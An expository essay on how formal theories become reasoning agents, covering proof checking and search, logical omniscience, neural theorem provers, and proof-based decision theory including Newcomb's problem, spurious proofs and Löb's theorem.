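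Even a consistent theory gives no protection if the checker accepts something that isn't a proof. No one reported an error of this kind in the core checker of Lean 3. Lean 4 added features to make the checker faster, and according to Carneiro, these introduced some errors. He wrote a second checker, in Lean itself, that can check all of Mathlib but takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the original. He also began to prove it correct, and in doing so found an error in the original checker, which has since been fixed. PA has a practical advantage because a program that checks its proofs can be short enough for a person to read in full.

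## How a set of axioms becomes a procedure for drawing conclusions

In a comment on Nesov's post, a reader objected that ZFC and PA are sets of axioms and do not describe how an agent reasons. Nesov replied that the agent instead reasons *using* ZFC or PA, meaning the axioms together with a deductive system (the rules of inference).

As Nesov says, the axioms and rules together determine everything the agent could ever prove, but they do not determine which step it takes next. The rules allow the robot at the door to substitute s₀ for s in D2, which is a step towards its plan. They also allow it to substitute pull(s₀) or pull(pull(pull(s₀))), which does not help. To get a working reasoner from a theory, a designer has to add a way of choosing steps and a condition for stopping.

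### Why a theory needs rules as well as axioms

A designer might hope to do without rules by turning each one into another axiom. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this fails. In his dialogue, the Tortoise accepts two sentences from a proof in Euclid but not the conclusion:

- E1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- E2. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
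- Z. The two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept H1: "if E1 and E2 are true, Z is true". The Tortoise accepts H1 but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks it to accept H2: "if E1, E2 and H1 are true, Z is true". The Tortoise accepts H2, but still not Z. Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

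A formal theory with E1, E2, H1, H2 and so on as its axioms, but with no rules, has the same problem. Only its axioms have proofs, and Z is not one of them. Adding modus ponens is enough to solve it. If we write H1 as E1 → (E2 → Z), one use of the rule with E1 gives E2 → Z, and a second use with E2 gives Z.

Designers can still choose how much of the logic to put into axioms and how much into rules. Some textbook systems have modus ponens as their only rule and use axiom schemas for the rest. Systems of *natural deduction* have no logical axioms and use a dozen or so rules instead, but they prove the same theorems.

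Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody published a reply to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Many readers conclude from it that we should not confuse a rule with a premise. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, points out that the Tortoise could accept the rule "from E1 and E2, infer Z" and still not infer Z, because it also needs a disposition to draw the conclusion.

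In a program, this disposition is a piece of code. Some part of the program has to look for sentences φ and φ → ψ in its list and add ψ. Storing the text of modus ponens in memory does not do this by itself. The designer can make this part an interpreter that reads its rules from a file, but the interpreter must itself run as code, and the regress ends when a processor carries out an instruction.

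### Implication and inference

A program that can apply a rule should not always do so. Harman distinguishes implication, which is a relation between sentences, from inference, which is a change in what someone believes. Modus ponens concerns implication: φ and φ → ψ always imply ψ. But it does not follow that a person who believes both should come to believe ψ.

One reason is that ψ may be absurd. Suppose the robot pulls the lever and its camera shows that the door is still shut. D1 to D3 imply that the door is open. A sensible person would conclude that the lever is faulty and give up D3. Logic shows that the axioms and the observation cannot all be true, but not which of them to give up. An agent that only derives theorems from a fixed theory never gives up an axiom. If the designer adds the observation as an axiom, the theory becomes inconsistent and proves every sentence. The designer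 therefore has to supply a separate procedure for revising the theory, or write axioms that allow for broken levers.

Harman thinks that someone who finds an inconsistency, such as a paradox they can't see how to resolve, may reasonably live with it and try to keep it isolated. An agent that reasons in first-order logic can do this only if its rules or its search are limited.

Another reason not to draw a conclusion is that it may be useless. Anyone who believes φ could also infer "φ and φ", "φ or the moon is made of cheese", and so on without end. Harman argues that it would be irrational to fill a finite memory with such trivialities. People explicitly believe only a limited number of things, and implicitly believe whatever these obviously imply. For example, most people have never thought about 10,002 + 1, but they implicitly believe that it is 10,003. An agent can do the same by storing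 its axioms and deriving other sentences when it needs them.

Harman also notes that implication does not preserve high probability when there are several premises. If a proof uses 100 independent premises, each 99 percent likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is only about 37 percent. This matters for a long list of claims about levers, lamps and cables, but hardly for the axioms of PA.

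Some philosophers reply that Harman defines reasoning too narrowly, since people also reason without changing their beliefs, as when they work out what would follow from an assumption they reject. An agent that compares actions does this routinely. It can prove "if A = 1 then U = 10" without believing that A = 1.

### The simplest proof search

The following procedure works for any theory whose proofs a program can check. It goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, until it finds a proof of a target sentence or reaches a limit on length:

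```
search(target, limit):
    for n = 1, 2, ..., limit:
        for each string s of n symbols:
            if is_proof(s) and the last line of s is target:
                return s
    return "no proof found"
```

is_proof(s):
    for each line of s:
        if the line is not an axiom or a law of logic,
           and does not follow by a rule from earlier lines:
            return false
    return true
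```

The axioms and rules appear only in `is_proof`, so the rest of the program is the same for PA and ZFC. Without the limit, the search would find a proof of every provable target but run forever on unprovable ones.

Drawing conclusions this way takes an enormous amount of computation. We can write proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) with 16 symbols: 0, S, +, ·, =, two brackets, six logical connectives and quantifiers, the letter x, a prime for making more variables, and a line break.

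The earlier six-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2 has 74 of these symbols, counting line breaks. About 8 × 10⁸⁷ strings are shorter, and at a billion billion strings per second the program would need about 3 × 10⁶² years to get through them. Even if the rules allowed a proof of only 40 symbols, the program would take about 3 × 10²¹ years to reach it.

A computer can check the same proof in a tiny fraction of a second. If each line also names the rule and the earlier lines it comes from, as in the tables above, the checker has to look at each line only once, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof.

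NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. One example is whether a given sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. The P versus NP problem is whether programs can also solve all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists expect that they cannot. Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, remarking that if the search for a proof took only about n or n² steps, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions.

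Nearly all the strings in the simple search are gibberish. A better program starts from the axioms and applies the rules, so that everything it writes is a proof of something. But the number of proofs still multiplies with each step. If there are 20 possible steps at every point, there are about 10³⁹ ways to take 30 of them. In PA there are infinitely many possible steps, since the program can substitute any term for x in P3.

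Poesia and Goodman (2022), in *Peano*, measured the difficulty on school algebra. They note that languages such as Lean also allow infinitely many valid next steps, so they designed a proof language (called Peano, but different from PA) that always allows only finitely many. They estimated that a program choosing steps at random would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the shortest solution of x + 1 = 2.

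A program that learned from its own successes did better. It solved all the problems in the first two of five sections from Khan Academy, an online school, but only trivial equations in the later ones. Solutions in the first two sections had up to six steps. Poesia and Goodman then let the program turn patterns in its earlier solutions into single steps. With a step such as "simplify", solving an equation like x + 1 = 10 takes three steps instead of nine: subtract 1 from both sides, simplify the left and simplify the right. The program eventually solved all the problems. The axioms stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the search.

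### True, provable, and proved by the agent

Nesov distinguishes truth in a model, provability in the theory, and what the agent itself proves. By the completeness theorem, a sentence is provable exactly if it is true in all models of the theory. The agent proves less, because at some point it has to stop and act. Suppose an agent could somehow check every proof in PA of up to 1,000 symbols:

| Sentence | True in the standard model | Provable in PA | Proved by the agent |
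|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1000 + 1000 = 2000 | yes | yes | no |
| Con(PA) | yes | no | no |
| ¬Con(PA) | no, but true in some nonstandard models | no | no |

The agent misses the second sentence because the numerals alone contain 4,000 successor symbols. The last two rows assume that PA is sound.

A contradiction can also be provable without being proved by the agent. If the agent will do action 2, its axioms together with the assumption A = 1 are inconsistent. But the obvious way to derive the contradiction is to write out the agent's whole run, which the agent cannot do before the run is over. It may therefore reason about A = 1 without finding the contradiction.

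Nesov mentions three ways to stop the search, and the choice affects what the agent proves and how easily its theory can describe it. With a limit on the number of proof steps, the program gives the same output on every computer, so the axiom Out(g, A) describes it correctly. A time limit works just as well if the program counts its own steps. If it reads a clock instead, a faster computer may find more proofs and choose a different action, and the theory needs further axioms about the computer's speed.

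The remaining option is to stop as soon as the agent proves any sentence from a chosen set. The robot does this when it stops at its first proof that some state has an open door. If none of the chosen sentences has a proof, the search never ends, so a careful designer adds a step limit. The agent may also stop too soon. If the set includes "A = 1 → U = 5", the agent may stop after proving it and never discover that action 2 gives 10.

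No theorem of PA or ZFC determines how long an agent should search. Harman holds that even for people, practical considerations bear on whether to look into something, how much time to spend on it and when to stop. For an agent, how long to search depends on the resources that computing uses and on how much a better action would be worth.

### Logical omniscience

Many formal models of knowledge don't distinguish what an agent can prove in principle from what it has proved. In the usual model, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible situation compatible with the agent's information. The theorems of PA are true wherever its axioms are true, so an agent that knows the axioms also knows every fact about prime numbers that can be proved from them. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls this consequence absurd. Philosophers call the problem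 *logical omniscience*.

Parikh connects it with an older puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can learn from a deduction if its conclusion is already implicit in the premises. Nesov's distinction suggests an answer. A deduction changes which sentences the agent has proved and can act on, even though it doesn't change which sentences are provable.

*Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, illustrates the problem with two agents who talk about chess. Chess is a finite game, so its rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. The first agent learns that the second knows the rules, and concludes that the second must know whether White can force a win. The second agent reasons the same way about itself and agrees, although it could never carry out the calculation. An agent that assumes others know everything their beliefs imply will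 make such mistakes when it predicts what they will do.

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, models belief more realistically. An agent has an initial set of beliefs, written as sentences in an internal language, and a deduction process, which Konolige models as a set of rules. The rules may be incomplete, so the agent may not derive every consequence of its initial beliefs. It believes whatever it can derive from them with those rules.

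Suppose the robot has modus ponens but no rule for reasoning backwards from a false conclusion. It believes "if the battery is charged, the lamp is on" and "the lamp is not on". Anyone with the full rules of logic can infer that the battery is not charged, but this robot never will, however long it runs. Another agent can represent this limitation accurately by including only the weaker rules in its model of the robot.

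Nesov's agent has all the rules of logic but stops after a while, whereas Konolige's has fewer rules but applies them as often as possible, so it believes all their consequences, including ones that take a million steps to derive. A designer can combine the two limits by building a maximum number of steps into the rules. For example, every sentence could carry a count of the steps used to derive it, and no rule would apply once the count reached 100.

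Limited rules also make it harder to tell why a search for a proof failed. With the full rules of logic, either the axioms are too weak or the search has not gone far enough. Incomplete rules add a third possibility, that the sentence is true in every model of the axioms but the rules cannot derive it, so strengthening the axioms or searching longer may not be the right fix.

### Calculation inside a proof

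An agent can also save work by not deriving everything from axioms. To prove 1000 + 1000 = 2000 in PA, a program has to use P4 a thousand times, while a processor adds the numbers in a single instruction. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978) describes FOL, a program written at Stanford that combined proof with direct computation.

FOL built proofs interactively with a user. To prove that Socrates is mortal if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, the user first declared the symbols and then gave five commands. The first assumed the two premises, the second extracted "all men are mortal", the third applied it to Socrates, the fourth concluded that Socrates is mortal, and the fifth turned the result into a conditional that no longer depended on the assumption. Two of these steps used a procedure that decides whether a sentence follows by the laws for "and", "or",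 "not" and "if", so the user did not have to spell out every small step.

Weyhrauch attached programs to the symbols of a theory to handle calculations. In his version of PA, + had an ordinary addition program, < had a program for comparing numbers, and so on. FOL could simplify 2 + 3 < pred(7), where pred gives the previous number, by computing that 5 < 6 and returning "true" without using any axioms.

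He called such a collection of programs a *simulation structure* and described it as the computable part of a model. It can be very incomplete. In one of his examples, it contains addition and the numerals 2 and 3, and its only facts about order are that 2 is less than 3 and that 5 is not less than 2. FOL cannot evaluate "5 < 2" because the numeral 5 isn't connected to a number. But it can evaluate "2 + 3 < 2" because the addition program produces the number 5.

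Programs of this kind cannot evaluate "for all" or "there is", which may require checking infinitely many cases. Weyhrauch remarks that this is why we need logic, since a single sentence can cover an infinite amount of computation.

The factorial shows how calculation and rewriting work together. The factorial of n is defined as 1 if n = 0, and otherwise as n times the factorial of n − 1. Calculation alone fails immediately on the factorial of 3, because no program is attached to the factorial symbol. Rewriting alone never ends, because without calculation FOL cannot determine that 3 = 0 is false and drop the first case, so it keeps replacing the factorial with its definition. When FOL alternates the two, it gets 3 · 2 · 1 · 1, which the multiplication program evaluates to 6.

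Weyhrauch stresses that each step follows logically from the definitions and the attachments, so FOL cannot compute a wrong result if those are correct. Attachments make FOL faster, but they do not come with proofs, so the designer has to trust more code. If someone attached a faulty multiplication program, FOL would derive false theorems from true axioms.

FOL could also use theorems about proofs as shortcuts. For example, a formula built only from sentence letters and "if and only if" is a law of logic when every letter occurs an even number of times. In (P ↔ Q) ↔ (Q ↔ P), each letter occurs twice, so FOL could accept the formula by counting letters instead of constructing a proof. This is safe only if FOL's assumptions about its own proofs are correct.

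### Neural networks that propose steps

Many current systems use a neural network to search for proofs and a proof assistant such as Lean to check them. The network's suggestions don't have to be correct, because Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its core that checks finished proofs, rejects any proof that breaks the rules.

To prove that 0 + n = n for every n, the system starts with this sentence as its goal. The network outputs a *tactic*, a command that replaces a goal with simpler ones. If the tactic is induction, Lean produces two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, and the second is 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1 with the assumption that 0 + n = n. Both follow as in the earlier proof in PA.

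The network might instead propose splitting the goal into the cases "n is 0" and "n is a successor". Lean allows this too, but the second case comes without the induction hypothesis, and working it out leads back to the original goal. Both tactics are valid, so choosing induction depends on a sense of which steps tend to succeed.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Lean, like the rules of those games, determines without human judges whether an attempt has succeeded. Language models that reason in ordinary prose, by contrast,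 produce arguments that are hard to verify (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which only 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the result took several days of computation, while contestants have nine hours. The network made the search for proofs possible, but searching still took far more computation than checking them.

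A system can also search in ordinary mathematical prose and use Lean only afterwards. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reports new results that an internal version of its model Astra found this way. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean.

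In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

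About 42 percent of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal version could contain errors. It had made a similar point in February about a set of ten research problems, writing in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that without expert review it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct.

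### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal sentence, but not that the sentence means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "if x − y = 0, then x = y" is true of ordinary subtraction but false in Lean for x = 3 and y = 5. Lean also proves that x − y + y is never less than x, but a reader who forgets the convention may not notice that for x = 3 and y = 5 the value is 5 rather than 3. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean's definitions has to compare the formal sentence with the original claim.

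The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. It doesn't check whether the axioms are true either. If the robot's theory were written in Lean, the kernel would accept the proof that pulling the lever opens the door, even with the cable cut.

Conditional statements need particular care because a theory that disproves the condition also proves the whole statement, whatever its conclusion. Suppose a typing error makes a theorem assume that some number is both less than 5 and greater than 7. No number meets this condition, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Similarly, if an agent's theory proves that A is not 1, it also proves A = 1 → U = 10, whatever action 1 would actually have led to.

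## How a proof leads to an action

An agent takes only one of its possible actions, so every consequence statement about another action has a false premise and is true whatever utility it mentions. An agent that chooses by comparing such statements therefore seems to have nothing reliable to compare. In 2010, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that chooses this way and still chooses well, in the post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

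Slepnev's setting has two deterministic programs. `agent()` returns a number that stands for an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both. In the agent's theory, A is the output of `agent()` and U is the output of `world()`.

The agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length and collects every consequence statement A = a → U = u that they prove. It then takes the action from the statement with the largest u. If it finds no such statement, it can return 0 or pick an action at random.

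### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev tried the agent on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box 1 contains 1,000, and box 2 contains either 1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box 2 alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 in box 2 if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and has left it empty otherwise. As a program:

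```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent() == 2: box2 = 0
    else:            box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2: return box1 + box2
    else:            return box2
```

The call that fills box 2 is the prediction, and the later call is the actual choice. Both run the same program, so the prediction is always right.

If A = 1, box 2 contains 1,000,000 and the agent takes only that. If A = 2, box 2 is empty and the agent gets the 1,000 from box 1. The theory therefore proves two consequence statements:

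- A = 1 → U = 1000000
- A = 2 → U = 1000

The proofs are short because they use only the code of `world()`. The agent does not have to examine its own code. It takes action 1 and gets 1,000,000.

### Why the chosen statement is true

The agent makes the premise A = 1 true by taking action 1. If its theory is sound, U is then 1,000,000, as the statement about action 1 implies. The statement about action 2 is vacuously true because its premise is false, just like A = 2 → U = 7.

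If the agent's theory is sound, it has no proof of A = 2 → U = 2000000 within the agent's limit. Suppose the agent found such a proof, and 2,000,000 was the highest utility it found. It would then take action 2 (both boxes), which makes the premise true, so U would have to be 2,000,000. But `world()` returns 1,000 for action 2, so the theory would have proved something false.

The same reasoning works for other worlds. The agent always receives the highest utility that it finds in a consequence statement. If it finds the correct statement for the best action, it gets at least that action's utility, whatever it has proved about the other actions.

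The agent also cannot prove in time that the actions it will not take are impossible. If it proved that A is not 2, it could then prove A = 2 → U = u for an enormous u, and would take action 2 after all. Slepnev regards this as a workable meaning of "could" for a deterministic program. The program has complete information about itself and still compares several actions without reaching a contradiction.

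An agent can choose badly even when its consequence statements are true, as a commenter on the post showed. Suppose the utility U is 1,000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2, and the agent relies on another program to estimate the probabilities of statements. The program assigns 99 percent probability to both "if A = 1 then U = 1" and "if A = 2 then U = 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, but the agent gets 995 less than it could have.

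### A prediction written in different code

Another commenter suggested a simpler method. The agent could replace every call to `agent()` in the world's program with 1, run the modified program, do the same with 2, and choose the number that gives the higher payoff. This works for the code above, but in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which this method fails.

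In Nesov's version, the predictor runs a program `agent2()`, which always returns the same number as `agent()` but may look completely different. An agent that replaces only the calls to `agent()` changes its choice but leaves the prediction as it is:

| Prediction | Utility of action 1 | Utility of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Action 2 seems better by 1,000 whatever the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has foreseen this, so the agent gets 1,000. Causal decision theory, the academic standard according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), also keeps the prediction fixed, since the choice does not cause it. Its defenders say taking both boxes is rational because the boxes are already full or empty.

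An agent that searches for proofs can instead prove that `agent()` and `agent2()` return the same number. The two consequence statements then follow as before, and the agent takes only box 2. Nesov concludes that an agent should use the definitions of A and U to work out where in the world its action has effects, rather than be told by its designer.

This approach assumes that the utility depends only on the number the agent returns. If `world()` can inspect the agent's code or measure how long it runs, no agent does well in every world, because for any agent, some world penalises exactly that agent's program.

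### Definitions and values

The agent's program has to recognise an action by its text. It contains commands for "1" and "2", and can carry out the action in A = 1 → U = 1000000 because the symbol 1 appears there. The symbol A also stands for the action, and the theory proves that A equals 1 or that it equals 2, but the program can't carry out "do A" as a command. Nesov therefore gives the agent a list of terms that count as actions and another of terms that count as utilities. The agent ignores the theorem A = A → U = U because neither A nor U is on a list.

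The agent knows A and U only through their definitions, and it must not learn their values while it is searching. If it proved A = 2, it could also prove that action 1 would yield an enormous utility, and it would take that action instead.

Knowing the utility in advance is almost as bad. Suppose the agent has proved U = 1000 and then proves A = 1 → U = 500. Together these imply that if A = 1, U is both 1000 and 500. From this contradiction the agent can derive A = 1 → U = 1000000000, so it takes action 1. Since A = 1 is now true, U would have to be both 1000 and 500, so the theory is inconsistent.

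An agent with a consistent theory avoids this because the obvious way to prove what it will do is to write out a record of its whole run, and it cannot finish that record before the run ends.

### Why the action rule stays outside the theory

One might want to state the entire decision as a theory, including the rule that the agent takes the best action. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed three axioms for this. With the actions numbered as in Slepnev's code, they are:

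- N1. A = 1 ∨ A = 2
- N2. (A = 1 ∧ U = 1000000) ∨ (A = 2 ∧ U = 1000)
- N3. ∀a ∀b ∀u ∀v (((A = a → U = u) ∧ (A = b → U = v) ∧ u > v) → ¬(A = b))

N3 is the action rule. In words, if action a leads to more utility than action b, the agent does not take b. The commenter meant the agent to reason as in lines 1 to 4 below, and a reply carried on from there:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 → U = 1000000 | N2 |
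| 2 | A = 2 → U = 1000 | N2 |
| 3 | ¬(A = 2) | from 1 and 2, by N3 |
| 4 | A = 1 | from 3, by N1 |
| 5 | A = 2 → U = 1000000000 | from 3, since the premise is false |
| 6 | ¬(A = 1) | from 1 and 5, by N3 with 2 for a and 1 for b |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so the theory proves every sentence and could justify either action.

The rule in Slepnev's program does not cause this trouble, because it applies only to consequence statements that the agent has *proved* within its limit. N3 applies to every *true* consequence statement, including line 5, which is true of any agent that takes action 1. N3 therefore turns line 5 into a reason for taking action 2.

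The agent cannot in general derive line 4 from the definition of A, even though that definition describes its program, including the action rule. Besides finding lines 1 and 2, the agent would have to prove that its search will not find a statement with a higher utility for action 2. An inconsistent theory would prove such a statement, so ruling one out in general requires assuming that the theory is consistent, which the theory cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

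The commenter then considered a repair in which N3 is about a separate constant, F, for the agent's final action. But N2 would still give the utility of A, and nothing would connect that utility to F.

### Proof-based updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein give a similar algorithm as a definition of the best choice, which they call proof-based updateless decision theory. It chooses between *policies*. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does for each thing it might observe. The designer supplies a list of possible outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of policies:

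```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if PA proves "if the agent's policy is p, the outcome is o":
            return p
return the first policy on the list
```

In one blackmail example, a researcher has the agent's source code and can predict what it will do. He can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He does not want to lose money, so he releases the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay.

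The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The algorithm starts with outcome 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher leaves an agent alone if he predicts that it will refuse, so it returns Refuse.

The proofs can be any length, so the algorithm needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. A program that searches for a proof of φ halts exactly when φ has a proof, so the oracle can determine what PA proves. Soares and Fallenstein accept the need for an oracle because they want to define the best choice, not to build the agent.

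If PA is sound, an agent that runs this algorithm gets the best outcome that any policy provably achieves, for the same reason as Slepnev's agent. Soares and Fallenstein's argument for this relies on too strong a claim, that PA cannot prove of any policy that the algorithm will not return it. If Refuse comes first on the list, the algorithm returns it after finding one proof. PA can verify that proof and so prove that the algorithm does not return Pay. This does no harm, because the algorithm returns Refuse without evaluating what paying would lead to.

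### Spurious proofs

Consider a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. An agent with a different search or action rule from Slepnev's can go wrong even here. Suppose it stops as soon as it has one consequence statement for each action, and the first two it finds are these:

- A = 1 → U = 5
- A = 2 → U = 0

The agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Since A is not 2, the statement A = 2 → U = 0 is true. The proof was valid and the theory may be sound, but the agent has chosen the worse action. Because it never takes action 2, it never receives the 10 that would show that the statement was misleading.

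Such a proof would justify itself, but this doesn't show that one exists. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent for which such a proof does exist. The agent can take a five-dollar bill (action 1) or a ten-dollar bill (action 2). It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if A = 1 then U = x, and if A = 2 then U = y" in which x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five dollars, and otherwise it takes the ten. The rule looks harmless because ten is more than five, so nobody would expect the agent to find such a proof.

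Let P be the sentence (A = 1 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 2 → U = 0).

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search can reach. The agent finds it, or one of another such sentence, and takes the five dollars.
2. The agent gets 5, so A = 1 → U = 5 is true.
3. The agent does not take action 2, so A = 2 → U = 0 is true as well. Hence P is true.

This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves "if P has a proof, then P". By Löb's theorem, any theory that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence. So P has a proof, and more computing time makes the agent worse, because it takes the five dollars if it searches long enough.

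The argument does not work for Slepnev's agent. A proof of P would not make that agent take the five dollars, because it would also find A = 2 → U = 10 and act on the higher number. But the agent is safe only if its limit is high enough for it to find the correct statement. In a later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls the limit a "magic constant" because the designer cannot derive it from the world's program.

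Checking that a proof is valid does not protect an agent from spurious proofs either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious supplier can give the agent a proof that is both valid and spurious. The paper credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem.

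### Taking any action that the theory rules out

The 2011 post gives a remedy that Slepnev had worked out with Nesov. It looks perverse at first. The agent uses a theory S, such as PA, and a halting oracle, and proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a a utility u such that S proves A = a → U = u. If some action has none, give up.
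3. Take the action with the highest utility.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It is a threat that the agent never carries out if S is sound. Slepnev proves two lemmas about Newcomb's problem to show how it works. In the world that pays 5 or 10, they become:

*Lemma 1. S proves A = 1 → U = 5 and A = 2 → U = 10.* Both follow from the world's program alone.

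*Lemma 2. S proves no other utility for either action.* Suppose S also proved A = 2 → U = 0. Together with Lemma 1, this would imply that action 2 gives both 10 and 0, so S would prove that A is not 2. The agent would then take action 2 in step 1, so S would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. The same argument applies to action 1.

So in step 2 the agent finds only 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and it takes action 2. In Newcomb's problem, it takes box 2 alone.

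A proof in S that A is not 2 would make S unsound, but not necessarily inconsistent. The post originally said it would make S inconsistent, and readers corrected this. Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2. If S proves that A is not 1, the agent takes action 1. S can prove this too by checking the first proof, so S is inconsistent. But if S proves that A is not 2, it can prove that the agent takes action 2 only if it can also prove that the check for action 1 found no proof that A is not 1. That would amount to S proving its own consistency. S may therefore be consistent even though it proves a false statement about the agent.

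For the same reason, S cannot prove Lemma 2. ZFC can prove it for an agent that uses PA, because ZFC proves that all theorems of PA are true. So the designer can be certain of something about the agent that the agent cannot prove.

Step 2 is the weak point in games with several players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two identical agents act alike, so S proves that cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Both agents therefore cooperate. If the players have different programs or different payoffs, an action may have no provable utility. Slepnev had no general solution for such games.

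### Doing without the oracle

An agent from 2012 replaces the oracle with a second, longer search:

1. Search for consequence statements until there is at least one for each action. Let L be the length of the longest proof among these.
2. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that the agent does not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

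Suppose this agent is choosing between 5 and 10 and finds a spurious proof of A = 2 → U = 0 in step 1. Any such proof has to mention U, whose definition contains the world's program, so L is probably larger than the length of that program. The correct proof of A = 2 → U = 10 follows directly from the program and is much shorter than 10^L. Together, the two proofs give a proof that A is not 2, also shorter than 10^L. The agent finds this proof in step 2 and takes action 2, so its theory has proved something false. If the theory is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

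If the agent searched only up to L + 1, two statements about the same action might have proofs of almost equal length, and there would be little reason to prefer the one with the slightly shorter proof. By searching up to 10^L, the agent keeps the first statement it finds only if every contradicting statement would need a vastly longer proof.

This agent always halts if each action has a provable consequence statement, but it is no more practical than one with an oracle. If L is 74, the length of the earlier proof that 1 + 1 = 2, step 2 has to check all proofs of fewer than 10⁷⁴ symbols. The agent can also fail if the spurious proof is short and the correct one is more than exponentially longer. Rewriting the world's program in an equivalent but more obscure way could cause this.

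### Calculating the choice in provability logic

Later versions describe agents in *provability logic*, where the symbol □ means "it is provable that" and formulas leave out the details of the proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses this logic to define agents that reason about each other, and gives a procedure for calculating what they do.

The procedure evaluates formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ is true at a level if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no levels below it, so everything is provable there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Each higher level is further from inconsistency. The agent's real action is the one it takes at every sufficiently high level.

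For example, Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm in the world that pays 5 or 10 first looks for a proof that action 1 gives 10, and then for a proof that action 2 gives 10:

| Level | □(A = 1 → U = 10) | □(A = 2 → U = 10) | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | false | true | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | false | true | 2 | 10 |

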